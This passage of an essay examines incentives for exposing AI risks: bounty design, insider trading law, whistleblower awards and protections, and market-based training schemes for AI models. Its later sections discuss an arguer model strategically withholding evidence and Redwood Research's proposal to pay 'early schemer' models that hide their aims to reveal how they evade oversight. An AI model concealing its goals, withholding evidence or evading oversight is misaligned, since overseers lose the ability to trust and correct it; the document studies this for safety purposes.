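Graded prizes make searching for flaws less financially risky. Suppose the investigator in the example also has a three in ten chance of finding a partial flaw worth $6,000, with the same chances of being first and of acceptance. The partial prize raises the expected payment from $1,200 to $2,064, which covers the cost of the search. The sponsor also learns about weaknesses that fall short of complete failure. But searchers can count on a partial prize only if the sponsor announces it in advance, as OpenAI did with the $10,000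 award for GPT-5. They cannot reliably estimate the value of smaller awards left to the company's discretion.

A sponsor could also raise the prize the longer a flaw goes unfound, to offset the growing difficulty of the search. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* points out that searchers then have to weigh a larger prize later against the risk that someone else reports first. Someone who has found the flaw and believes nobody else is close could keep quiet while the reward grows. For a dangerous flaw in a model already in use, a large fixed prize would be safer. Levermore credits Adam Gleave, the head of the research organisation FAR AI, with an alternative in which searchers describe the problem they expect to demonstrate and agree on a prize before they begin. They would still risk finding nothing, but would know what a successful demonstration was worth.

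## Insiders who risk more than they can earn

For a laboratory employee who already knows about a flaw, the main drawback of correcting the public estimate is the personal risk. If they trade on the flaw or report it, they could lose their job, their shares in the company and their prospects in a small industry.

### Pay, shares and silence

In May 2024, it emerged that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements that would bar them indefinitely from criticising the company. Those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused anyway. His shares were worth about $1.7 million according to Gantt, a law student writing for the blog OnLabor, and nearly $2 million according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch,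 2026). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the agreements.

Much of the pay at leading laboratories is in shares, which employees often cannot sell until the company arranges a sale. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this gives employers unusual power over their staff.

Employees also have recent dismissals to weigh. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, alleging a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information, as Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The three also said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over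 alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Staff could become afraid even if OpenAI's account is correct, because they may not know what the company will count as a breach.

Suppose an employee holds $1.7 million in shares and thinks that trading on a warning sign carries a 1% chance of losing them all. The expected loss is $17,000. In the running example, the employee who has seen the warning sign can expect to make $200 from the order book, so the trade makes sense only if the chance of losing the shares is below about 1 in 8,500.

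Using $17,000 as the cost of information in the earlier formula gives a break-even error of 74 percentage points. With the price at 2 cents, this employee would not trade even if they knew the true probability was 70%. A logarithmic market maker with b at $189,000, enough to pay an outsider to investigate, would raise the expected profit from the warning sign to about $15,900, which is still less than the expected loss.

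### Trading on confidential information

OpenAI has already fired an employee over prediction market trading. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a February 2026 Wired report that Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, told staff the person had used confidential information in connection with outside markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI's policies forbid using such information for personal gain. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades, so we do not know how much the employee earned or whether the information concerned safety.

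American law bans only some trading on secret information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026), which describes the law as of April. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees exchanges such as Kalshi, has a rule against fraud in swaps trading and regards many event contracts as swaps. A trader breaks the rule by using important nonpublic information in breach of a duty to whoever supplied it, which lawyers call misappropriation. Someone who got the information lawfully and owes nobody such a duty may generally trade on it.

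A laboratory's employees will rarely be in that position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig quotes a CFTC official as saying that people who trade on what they learn at work will probably breach a duty of confidence. Because misappropriation depends on deceiving the source of the information, a laboratory could perhaps make its employees' trades lawful by permitting them. But it would have little reason to do so, and Kalshi's rules would still exclude them. Kalshi bars anyone who has access to relevant nonpublic information or any influence over the outcome, whether or not they owe a duty to anybody. This excludes both staff and outside testers, who are most of the people an overseer would want to hear from.

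Some of the law is unsettled. In a case about digital collectibles, a federal appeals court held that a company's confidential information counts as property under the wire fraud statute only if it has commercial value to the company. A laboratory might struggle to show that an embarrassing test result has such value. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether the same limit applies to the CFTC's rule. One of several bills before Congress in April would ban any use of nonpublic information on prediction markets.

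Prosecutors have started to bring cases. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Charge Army Soldier for Prediction Markets Insider Trading* describes an April 2026 case, apparently the first criminal prosecution of its kind, against a soldier accused of making more than $400,000 from advance knowledge of the American operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. In May, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against a software engineer who allegedly risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made $1.2 million using Google's internal data (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The charges carry maximum sentences of 10, 20 and 20 years.

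Most bets on AI companies offer far less. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that in December 2025, four Polymarket accounts together made just over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. Nobody has shown that the four were insiders, but the sum suggests how much a well-timed bet on a popular AI question can earn. A bet on one laboratory's safety would probably pay less.

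### How traders get caught

Betting small amounts does not guarantee secrecy. Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary.

Timing can also identify a trader. Prosecutors say the Google engineer traded under the name AlphaRaccoon shortly after looking at the company's internal data. If ten people at a laboratory receive an alarming test report and an unknown account buys 5,000 shares the next day, the company has ten suspects and probably a log of who opened the file. In the running example, a $300 purchase moves the price from 2 cents to 10, so anyone watching would notice it. The employee would be harder to detect if they bought a few shares a week, but then the overseer would get the warning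 months late.

A final CFTC rule requires American exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, under a reporting regime that starts on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). The earlier proposal would have required them to record each trader's employer and occupation (Breen, *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*). If better records raised the chance of losing the shares from 1% to 5%, the employee's expected loss would rise from $17,000 to $85,000.

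Excluding insiders encourages market makers to offer more shares, which makes investigating more profitable for outsiders. The exclusion therefore makes some sense for questions that outsiders can research, but it is harder to defend for questions that only employees can answer.

### A leak for a few dollars

Insiders with little to lose may trade even when they can earn almost nothing. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ten days earlier, someone who knew the statement was coming had opened three markets on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, on whether a well-known letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

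The May market opened at 50%, and traders with no inside knowledge soon lowered it to 10%. A user who worked in AI and suspected that a letter was coming then made the price jump with bets of about 300 mana ($3) each, but other traders pushed it back down every time. On 23 May, a person who had seen the statement, the signatories and the release date told two others, and all three bet heavily on Yes.

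The insiders then tried to hide what they knew. They filled the comments with jokes, and a few agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying cheap shares. This misled one of the site's best forecasters, who was 95% sure that insiders were trading but on 29 May still put the chance of publication by the end of the month at 55%, bet on No and lost. On the morning of publication, the price was 59%. A signatory who had been refreshing the web page saw the statement appear and bought until the price reached 92%.

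Anyone watching the market could therefore have guessed more than a week early that something was coming. But until the secret was out, the price stayed far below the level that the best-informed traders knew was right. Outsiders had no good reason to trust the early jumps, which looked much like the random trades that Rasooly and Rozzi later made on the same site.

The leak is weak evidence that employees would reveal a danger. The secret was a statement about to be published, and nobody seems to have risked their job by betting on it. The question also existed only because an insider had thought to ask it. Even so, the Center asked the market's creator to delete the market because it feared an early leak would spoil the announcement. The creator sold their shares, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. A laboratory that wanted to stop a leak could threaten to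 fire its staff.

### Markets inside companies

A company can spare its employees the legal danger by running an internal market. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a 2021 review by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland for the lending company Upstart, found that Google, Microsoft, Ford, Intel and many other large firms had tried such markets, often with good results. At Siemens, a market predicted that a software project would miss its deadline, while the usual planning tools suggested it could be met. At Hewlett-Packard, a market with little trading forecast printer sales better than the company's own process. A study of three firms found that market forecasts had an average squared error up to 25% lower than expert forecasts.

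Most companies nevertheless stopped using internal markets. Hewlett-Packard's seems to have ended when a collaboration with academics did, and Google's ended after its main advocates left, although Google later started another. Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that companies abandon these markets than about why. They suggest that useful questions are hard to write, that the software was clumsy, and that managers may not notice a modest improvement in their decisions. Robin Hanson thinks companies drop the markets because they embarrass people by exposing hypocrisy and removing excuses. Yagudin and colleagues recommended that Upstart not adopt an internal market, except perhaps for limited purposes.

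A market on a laboratory's own safety would have further problems. An overseer would want private information from it, but Yagudin and colleagues cite a review of experiments which found that markets are much better at absorbing public information. Managers might also be able to see who had bet on an accident.

If the laboratory had to publish the price, a rise in the estimated risk could reduce the value of the company and of its employees' shares. For someone holding $1.7 million in shares, a fall of 0.012% would cancel the $200 profit from the warning sign. An internal market may therefore work better for predicting deadlines and sales than for predicting dangers that could reduce everyone's pay.

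### A share of the penalty

An employee can also take the information to a regulator, and some regulators pay for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions that result from their tips, as Beri and Baker (2026) describe in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. The sanctions must total more than $1 million. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people by mid-2025, an average of about $5 million each.

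No such scheme exists for AI safety. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report critical incidents. It pays whistleblowers no share of a penalty, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If California adopted the SEC's terms, an employee who reported violations that all drew the maximum penalty would receive:

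| Violations | Total penalty | 10% share | 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | $2 million | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| 6 | $6 million | $600,000 | $1.8 million |
| 17 | $17 million | $1.7 million | $5.1 million |

Reporting a single violation would earn the employee nothing, because a penalty of exactly $1 million does not exceed the threshold. To replace $1.7 million in shares, the employee would have to report six violations at the highest rate or 17 at the lowest.

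The employee also cannot count on an award. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. Most tips are unhelpful, so an insider with documents would have far better odds than those figures suggest, but they would still have to wait for an investigation and a penalty.

An award based on penalties also depends on someone having broken the law. The warning sign in the running example adds $80 million to the expected damage, yet the company may have done nothing illegal, leaving no penalty to share. Full compensation for the lost shares would cost about 2% of that $80 million. The public could easily afford this, but a scheme modelled on the SEC's could not pay it.

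### What happened to earlier whistleblowers

For their March 2026 study, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported.

Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of them, a range that reflects cases the sources did not settle. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, 43% to 57% suffered career damage, and four people received death threats. If an AI employee faced a one in four chance of losing $1.7 million in shares, the expected loss would be $425,000. A 30% share of two maximum penalties under the California example would exceed that loss, but the employee would need about a 71% chance of receiving it to break even.

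Money was a motive in 27% of the cases, while at least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them, so these figures don't show that awards are ineffective. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing.

The sample contains only people who spoke up, succeeded and became well known, so we can learn little from it about employees who kept quiet. Retaliation may also be more or less common in cases that never reach the newspapers. Only 13% sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to anonymous whistleblowers seldom becoming famous.

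They make ten recommendations for an office that would receive reports about AI:

- Pay whistleblowers a large share of any sanction, and set sanctions high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law.
- Ban retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
- Accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online system, and protect the office's computers well enough to keep identities secret.
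- Give the office enough staff and money to deal with its reports.
- Publicise the scheme, build trust in it through endorsements and visible funding, and advise people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report.

They suggest that whistleblowers should receive a larger share of the sanctions than the SEC's 10% to 30%, unless the sanctions are very large, because AI employees may be giving up lucrative careers.

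### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Protection from retaliation can encourage employees to share information even without an award, because they have less to lose. SB 53 provides some protection, but Gantt considers it too narrow. It covers employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Unless they are reporting a violation of SB 53 itself, they are protected only if the danger they report could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and arises in one of a few listed ways. The incident in the running example would just miss the financial threshold because its damage is exactly $1 billion.

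The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect all current and former employees and independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would not have to show that anyone had broken the law. Bullock and Arnold note that the bill covers reports made inside the company or to the government, but probably not to journalists. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither by 20 August, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them.

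The bill would give a successful claimant their job back, plus twice their lost pay, interest and other compensation. Someone on $300,000 a year who spent two years out of work would be owed $1.2 million in double back pay. But courts have not settled whether such remedies cover shares that an employee has not fully earned. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) therefore proposed in July, in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, that the bill mention shares explicitly. They wrote for two groups that support the bill, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment.

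Three of their other amendments would make reporting less risky for insiders. One would delete wording that protects reports of a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. As the bill stands, a company that ran one more test after seeing the warning sign could argue that it had responded, leaving the employee unprotected. Another would extend protection to outside testers who have access to a system under a written agreement but whom the laboratory does not pay. A third would treat any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer showed otherwise.

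The bill already makes confidentiality agreements unenforceable against protected reports. But employees may not know that, and the threat of a lawsuit can frighten them even if the company would lose. Gitau and colleagues would make it illegal to use such agreements to discourage reporting, a change modeled on an SEC rule under which one company paid an $18 million penalty. They would also extend the bill to cover violations of state AI laws, retaliation involving an employee's visa, and public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

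They propose fining companies that break the Act up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation. A company with $5 billion in revenue could owe $50 million, which is much more likely to deter it than a $1 million penalty. But the fine would punish the company for its treatment of the whistleblower, who would receive none of the money.

### False reports and delay

Large awards may attract false reports. Beri and Baker argue that their number matters less than how often they succeed. If regulators regularly fined innocent companies, companies would have less reason to obey the law. An office that pays awards only after proving a violation can avoid most of that harm.

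The office would still have to read the reports. Critics of the SEC's programme say that 30 to 50 people sift tens of thousands of tips a year, or between 500 and 830 each at the 2024 rate. AI now makes plausible reports easy to write, as people who run software bounties have found, and an overworked reviewer could miss the one report that mattered. This is a good reason to fund the office properly but a weak reason to keep awards small, since a small award would not cover what a well-informed employee has to lose.

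Payment might also displace moral motives, though the experimental evidence is mixed. In an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who could collect 15% to 25% of the money recovered, the three main motives were still integrity, justice and altruism.

Delay seems the more serious objection for AI, because the sponsor wants the warning before an accident. In the California example, an employee who reports the first violation earns nothing. If the company commits another violation every month, an employee who waits 17 months could collect $1.7 million even at the lowest rate, while the danger continues. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 67% of whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but few could have earned more by waiting.

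Competition reduces the temptation to wait, since a colleague may report first, but not when only one person knows. The office could cut the share of anyone who delayed without good reason, as the SEC's rules allow. It could also drop the $1 million threshold and pay a fixed minimum for a serious warning that proves correct, even if no law was broken. An employee would then gain little by waiting for violations to add up, and the payment could reflect the danger the employee revealed.

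## AI systems as the ones who correct errors

An AI model has no shares or career to lose by reporting a danger. During training, its developer gives the model's outputs scores, called rewards, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A reward is only a number, so the developer could set it as high as it liked for a correction. Researchers have therefore tried to build a market's incentives into training.

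### A market inside training

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed training two models together. One, here called the predictor, estimates what a person will conclude about a question after hearing the arguments. The other, the arguer, earns reward for changing that estimate. For a yes-or-no question, the training works like this:

1. The predictor gives the probability that the person will eventually answer yes.
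2. The arguer sees this figure and writes an argument meant to move the person as far from it as possible.
3. The predictor reads the argument and gives a new figure. The arguer's reward is the distance between the two.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictor's figures stop changing or the rounds run out.
5. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability. The predictor's reward depends on how close each of its figures came to that answer.

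Suppose the predictor starts by giving the safety incident in the running example a 2% chance. If the arguer describes the warning sign and the predictor raises its estimate to 10%, the arguer earns 0.08. Hubinger hopes the predictor will learn to anticipate such arguments and give the final answer immediately. The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the arguer.

The idea came from thinking about a trader who can influence the event being bet on. If a Yes share costs 2 cents and the trader can raise the event's probability to 10%, each dollar spent on shares returns $5 on average. Somebody will use any such opportunity, so a stable price must already account for everything these traders might do. In the training scheme, arguments replace the trader's actions and the person's opinion replaces the event.

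The predictor therefore learns what would persuade a person, whether or not it is true. Hubinger would let the arguer question earlier versions of itself and inspect their workings, so that it could earn reward in one round by exposing a lie from the previous round. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may still convince people more than any rebuttal does.

### When a correct prediction leaves nothing to earn

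An arguer facing a perfect predictor earns nothing, much as Grossman and Stiglitz's traders earn nothing from information already reflected in the price. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment on Hubinger's post that the arguer might therefore do better by holding back.

In Shah's example, someone flips a large number of coins and the question is how many came up heads. Both models have access to every coin. The person sees only the coins the arguer reveals, and assumes half of the others are heads. If the arguer reveals a random coin each round, the person's answer goes up by half for a head and down by half for a tail. With far more coins than rounds, the predictor cannot predict which coin the arguer will reveal next, so its figure also moves by about half. The arguer therefore keeps earning about 0.5 a round. It would earn nothing if the predictor gave the true total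 at the start and never had to change it.

The arguer can gain by withholding evidence even when there is time to reveal everything. For example, if a single coin has come up heads and there is one round, the person will answer "half a head" unless the arguer shows the coin. If the arguer always shows it, the predictor learns to predict 1 and the arguer earns nothing. If the arguer shows it half the time, the best prediction is 0.75, and the arguer earns 0.25 whether it shows the coin or not.

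Hubinger replied that an arguer like this is not myopic, which the scheme requires. A myopic arguer maximises its reward for the current round and treats the predictor as fixed, so it does not make itself unpredictable to teach the predictor to be less sure. An arguer that planned ahead could also release its information in tiny pieces, which is why another researcher, Paul Christiano, had given up on a similar proposal by Katja Grace. Hubinger would reward each round separately and have the predictor help people check both models for signs of planning. He conceded that nobody knew whether this would work, and Shah guessed that training would not reach the truth even in the coin example.

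The single coin gives some support to both of them. With one round, even a myopic arguer has a reason to keep quiet, because if the prediction is 1, silence leaves the person at 0.5 and earns the arguer 0.5. Extra rounds reduce the problem. If each model settles on its best response to the other, a myopic arguer shows the coin with probability one half in every round until it has been shown. The opening prediction is then 0.875 with two rounds and about 0.9995 with ten. So the problem nearly disappears for a simple fact and a truly myopic arguer, though an arguer that planned ahead would have no reason to let that happen.

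Shah also doubted that a person could check enough arguments to settle a long question. If the person can only verify the sum of two numbers at a time, adding up a long list takes about as many arguments as there are numbers. Hubinger suggested that the arguer could cite the predictor's own totals for the two halves of the list, leaving the person one sum to check. Shah objected that the person would then be trusting answers they could not verify, and that mistakes could support each other. For example, the false claims that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8 could each be used to justify the other.

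### Paying for context

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extended Hubinger's idea from yes-or-no questions to any decision and included the cost of producing each argument.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance. An AI model knows a fact that would raise the estimate to 40%, and context that would bring it back down to 20%. The forecaster pays for information in proportion to how much it seems to improve the forecast's logarithmic score. If the event happens, the fact alone improves the score by ln(4), and the fact with its context by only ln(2), so the model earns twice as much by leaving the context out.

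The gap is wider when averaged over both outcomes. Suppose the forecaster pays $10,000 per unit of score. Someone who has heard only the claim puts the probability at 40% and values the claim at $3,112. Someone who has also heard the context puts the probability at 20% and values the pair at $444. This second person would value the claim alone at −$471, because a forecast of 40% is worse than the original 10% when the right figure is 20%.

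In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's marginal-value mechanism, copies of the same model contribute in turn, and after each contribution the forecaster records what they would now decide. Once no copy adds anything further, the forecaster uses all the contributions to judge how much each one improved the decision. Each copy receives the value of its improvement minus the cost of producing it.

If the first copy makes the bare claim, a second copy can earn $915 by adding the context, leaving the first with a loss of $471. The first copy does better to give both the claim and the context and earn $444. (These figures leave out the cost of producing the information, which would have to be small.) The mechanism needs an open-ended number of speakers because a fixed group could collude to raise its total reward. The chance that another copy will contradict them should prevent collusion.

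Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that, in equilibrium, the first copy says something that no later copy can profitably add to, and every later copy stays silent. An addition may be unprofitable because it costs too much, or because another copy could answer it in turn. Of the statements that no later copy would add to, the first copy chooses the one that looks most valuable to a person who has heard nothing else. The proof assumes that the person updates their beliefs perfectly and that all the copies know the same things.

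### A true claim that is too expensive to defend

The statement that survives may not be the most useful one. In another of their examples, an overseer must choose between two options, A and B. At first A appears to be worth 1 and B 0, but the true values are the reverse. A model has a cheap, correct argument for B, but a second cheap argument appears to refute it, and answering the second argument would cost 100.

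If the first copy argues for B, a second copy will rebut it, and no third copy will spend 100 to correct the overseer on a decision worth 1. The overseer then goes back to A, concludes that the first copy did harm, and gives it a reward of −1. The first copy can predict this, so it says nothing, and the overseer makes the wrong choice.

Nobody makes the true claim because the stakes are low. If the decision were worth 1,000 and the rewards reflected that, a third copy could earn 900 by answering the refutation. The second copy would then lose by making the refutation, so it would keep quiet, and the first could safely tell the truth without anyone having to produce the expensive answer. A warning about $80 million of expected damage would justify a costly defence, but only if the developer scales the rewards to the importance of the question. In Hubinger's scheme, no argument about a yes-or-no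 question can earn more than 1, however important the question is.

Cheaper AI labour might make a sound defence easier to produce, but it also makes it easier to produce a plausible refutation, much as it made worthless bounty reports easier to write.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a limit on how far the information a model reveals can fall short of the best available, but they have not done so. The limit would be some measure of what the best information would cost to defend. In the example, such a limit would allow a loss of up to 100 on a decision worth 1, so it would guarantee nothing.

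They also propose a market in which AI agents buy information for people. Normally a seller cannot let a buyer read a secret before paying, because the buyer would no longer need to pay. An AI agent can read it, decide whether it is worth the price, and pass on only what it buys. The agent can also buy further information to help judge the first piece. This market could suit an overseer dealing with people who already hold information. But Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh consider it unsuitable when information is expensive to produce, as it would be for the $2,000 investigation.

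### Experiments without stakes

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried market making on 16 models from the GPT, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. One copy of a model gave a probability with its reasons, and another copy wrote a one-sentence argument to move it as far as possible. They continued for up to ten judgements, or until the last three lay within 0.2 of each other. The baseline was the model's own first answer. The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

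| Test | GPT | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| General knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Moral common sense (ETHICS) | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| Fairness (ETHICS) | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Individual results ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 20. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. Middle-sized models gained the most, perhaps because small ones could not follow the arguments and large ones had fewer mistakes to correct.

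These experiments provide little evidence about incentives, because there were no stakes. The researchers told the arguer to shift the prediction but gave it no money or training reward for doing so. Neither copy could learn to withhold arguments, the behavior that concerned Shah. The baseline also had only one attempt at each question, so some of the gain may have come from thinking for longer. And every question had a known answer, unlike most questions an overseer would want to ask.

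### Cheap research and small markets

AI models might also correct errors in ordinary markets. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in 2024 that AI could get good information from markets with as little as $10 of trading. A developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, and the copies will work on questions too obscure to interest human traders.

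The running example partly supports this. An outsider expects to earn about $22 from the investigation in the ordinary order book. If AI agents cut its cost from $2,000 to $20, someone could investigate at a profit without a subsidy. But only one investigator could expect to profit, because two agents racing each other would expect to earn $11 each. A hundredfold fall in cost also reduces the break-even error only tenfold, from 25 percentage points to 2.5, because the break-even error is proportional to the square root of the cost.

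Computing also costs money. The owner of an AI agent that trades on Manifold estimated that it used about $10 of computing a week and won play money worth roughly the same amount. An investigation of a frontier model might also involve running it on thousands of test tasks. Much of the $2,000 could then be spent on running those tasks, and an agent that reasons more cheaply would not reduce that part.

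If $20 does buy the research, a regulator could ask several AI systems for an estimate and take the median. It would then need a subsidised market mainly for information that its own AI agents cannot get.

### AI traders with real money

AI models lost money in early live tests on prediction markets. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money. They could trade only on a fixed list of subjects, and at least 71% of each model's settled bets were about the weather. On Polymarket, where they could choose their own markets, they lost an average of only 1.1% over four weeks, although one never traded.

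Some of the losses came from thin markets. The gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents, and the models frequently found nobody to trade with at their chosen price. Models that searched the web more or used more computing power did no better. Cheap labour makes prices more accurate only if the extra work produces better estimates, which it apparently did not do here.

Newer models do better. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts by 18 models with Kalshi and Polymarket prices at the time. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were slightly more accurate than the market. In a simulation, bets proportional to each model's disagreement with the price returned 29%, 27% and 39%, respectively. But the simulation assumed that buying never moves the price, which is far from true in a thin market.

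Gu and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 on Kalshi with $200 of real money for 26 days. It made about $161, a return of 80%, or 24% without its three best and three worst trades. It earned an average of 68 cents on each of its 236 orders. Few people would bother to trade for that little, which is Buterin's point. One short trial with $200 does not show that the method would work with larger sums.

An AI trader can also profit when its estimate is less accurate than the market price. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the price is 50%, the true probability is 60% and a model believes 90%. The model makes 10 cents on average on each share it buys at 50 cents, but with enough money it would push the price well past 60%. An overseer should therefore not take an AI trader's profits as proof that it makes prices more accurate.

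*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that how an agent chooses its bets matters as much as its forecasts. The team's agent had made $53.92 on Polymarket after 20 live predictions. The team also replayed its past decisions, keeping the forecasts but changing the betting rule. Equal bets lost 10.7%, bets proportional to the disagreement with the market lost 55.5%, and a rule that dropped doubtful forecasts and limited each bet earned 15.9%. In this sample of only a few dozen trades, the agent's biggest disagreements with the market tended to be its mistakes. A sensible trading program may therefore learn to ignore large gaps between its forecast and the market price, even though a real warning would create such a gap.

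Low-probability questions may be especially hard for AI forecasters. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that they did best relative to the market when prices were near 50%, and worst when traders largely agreed on the answer. A price of 2% on an AI accident looks like agreement, whether or not anyone has investigated. Outside prediction markets, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) found that two large groups of AI agents trading cryptocurrency showed no ability to predict price movements.

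### Many copies, few opinions

A thousand AI traders are worth much less than a thousand people if they all make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, put ten copies of a small Llama model into a simulated market with a logarithmic market maker. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70. The researchers estimated how many independent forecasters N copies are worth as

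N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. Ten copies are worth about 1.4 forecasters, and no number of copies can be worth more than 1/0.70, or 1.43. The market answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than the 70.2% that one copy managed alone, and increasing the number of copies to 40 made no difference.

The correlation between models seems to come partly from the training that makes them give answers people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Mixing models from different companies lowered it to about 0.40, at which ten traders are equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters. These were all small models answering quiz questions under a fixed betting rule, so the exact figures may not apply to the best current models.

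Larger models also share errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved questions from Metaculus and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That figure probably overstates how many mistakes the models share, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. The three models are old, but newer ones may not be more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer.

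For an overseer, shared errors matter most when a danger is easy to miss. Suppose each copy of a model has an even chance of overlooking the warning sign. Ten copies that fail independently will all miss it about one time in a thousand, but ten that always fail together will miss it half the time. The price will then look as though ten investigators had confirmed it. AI traders may still catch errors that people make. *TimeSeek* found only low to moderate correlations, from 0.19 to 0.41, between the size of models' errors and the size of the market's.

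Outside research cannot uncover a test result that exists only inside a laboratory. The employee who has seen it already has the information for free, and cheaper AI does not reduce the risk of losing $1.7 million in shares. An AI agent working inside the laboratory might see the same result, but its developer controls whether it can tell anyone.

### Paying a model to reveal what it hides

A model may also have private information about itself, such as a goal that it conceals from its developer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers whether people could buy that information. An early schemer is a model that hides its real aims but is too weak to have more than a 1% chance of eventually gaining significant control of the future. The model would show how it evades oversight, or report security holes it knows about, in return for a donation to a foundation that pursues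 its interests.

Whether the model would take the payment over staying silent depends on what it wants. Suppose it wants as many resources as possible, believes that silence gives it a 1% chance of controlling everything, and thinks there is a 50% chance that people will keep their promise. It would then refuse any offer below 2% of everything, which is more than any laboratory could offer. If it instead wants something that $1 million would fully pay for, such as a project to improve animal welfare, then with the same probabilities, accepting is fifty times as likely as staying silent to get it what it wants. To the public, $1 million is little more than 1% of the $80 million at risk in the running example.

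Even a model of the first kind might accept a deal if it thought its chances were far below 1%. More capable models will soon replace it, and they may not share its goals. Redwood Research adds that the model's help against its successors could be valuable enough to justify a generous offer.

The model also has reasons to doubt the promise. It cannot sue, because it is not a legal person. Developers sometimes train models on invented facts, so the offer might be a test. If negotiations fail, the company will still know what the model revealed, even though the model will have forgotten the negotiations. Redwood Research suggests appointing trustees to represent the model, compensating it for whatever it reveals during negotiations, and building a record of kept promises. Redwood is "tentatively optimistic" that people can make such offers credible.

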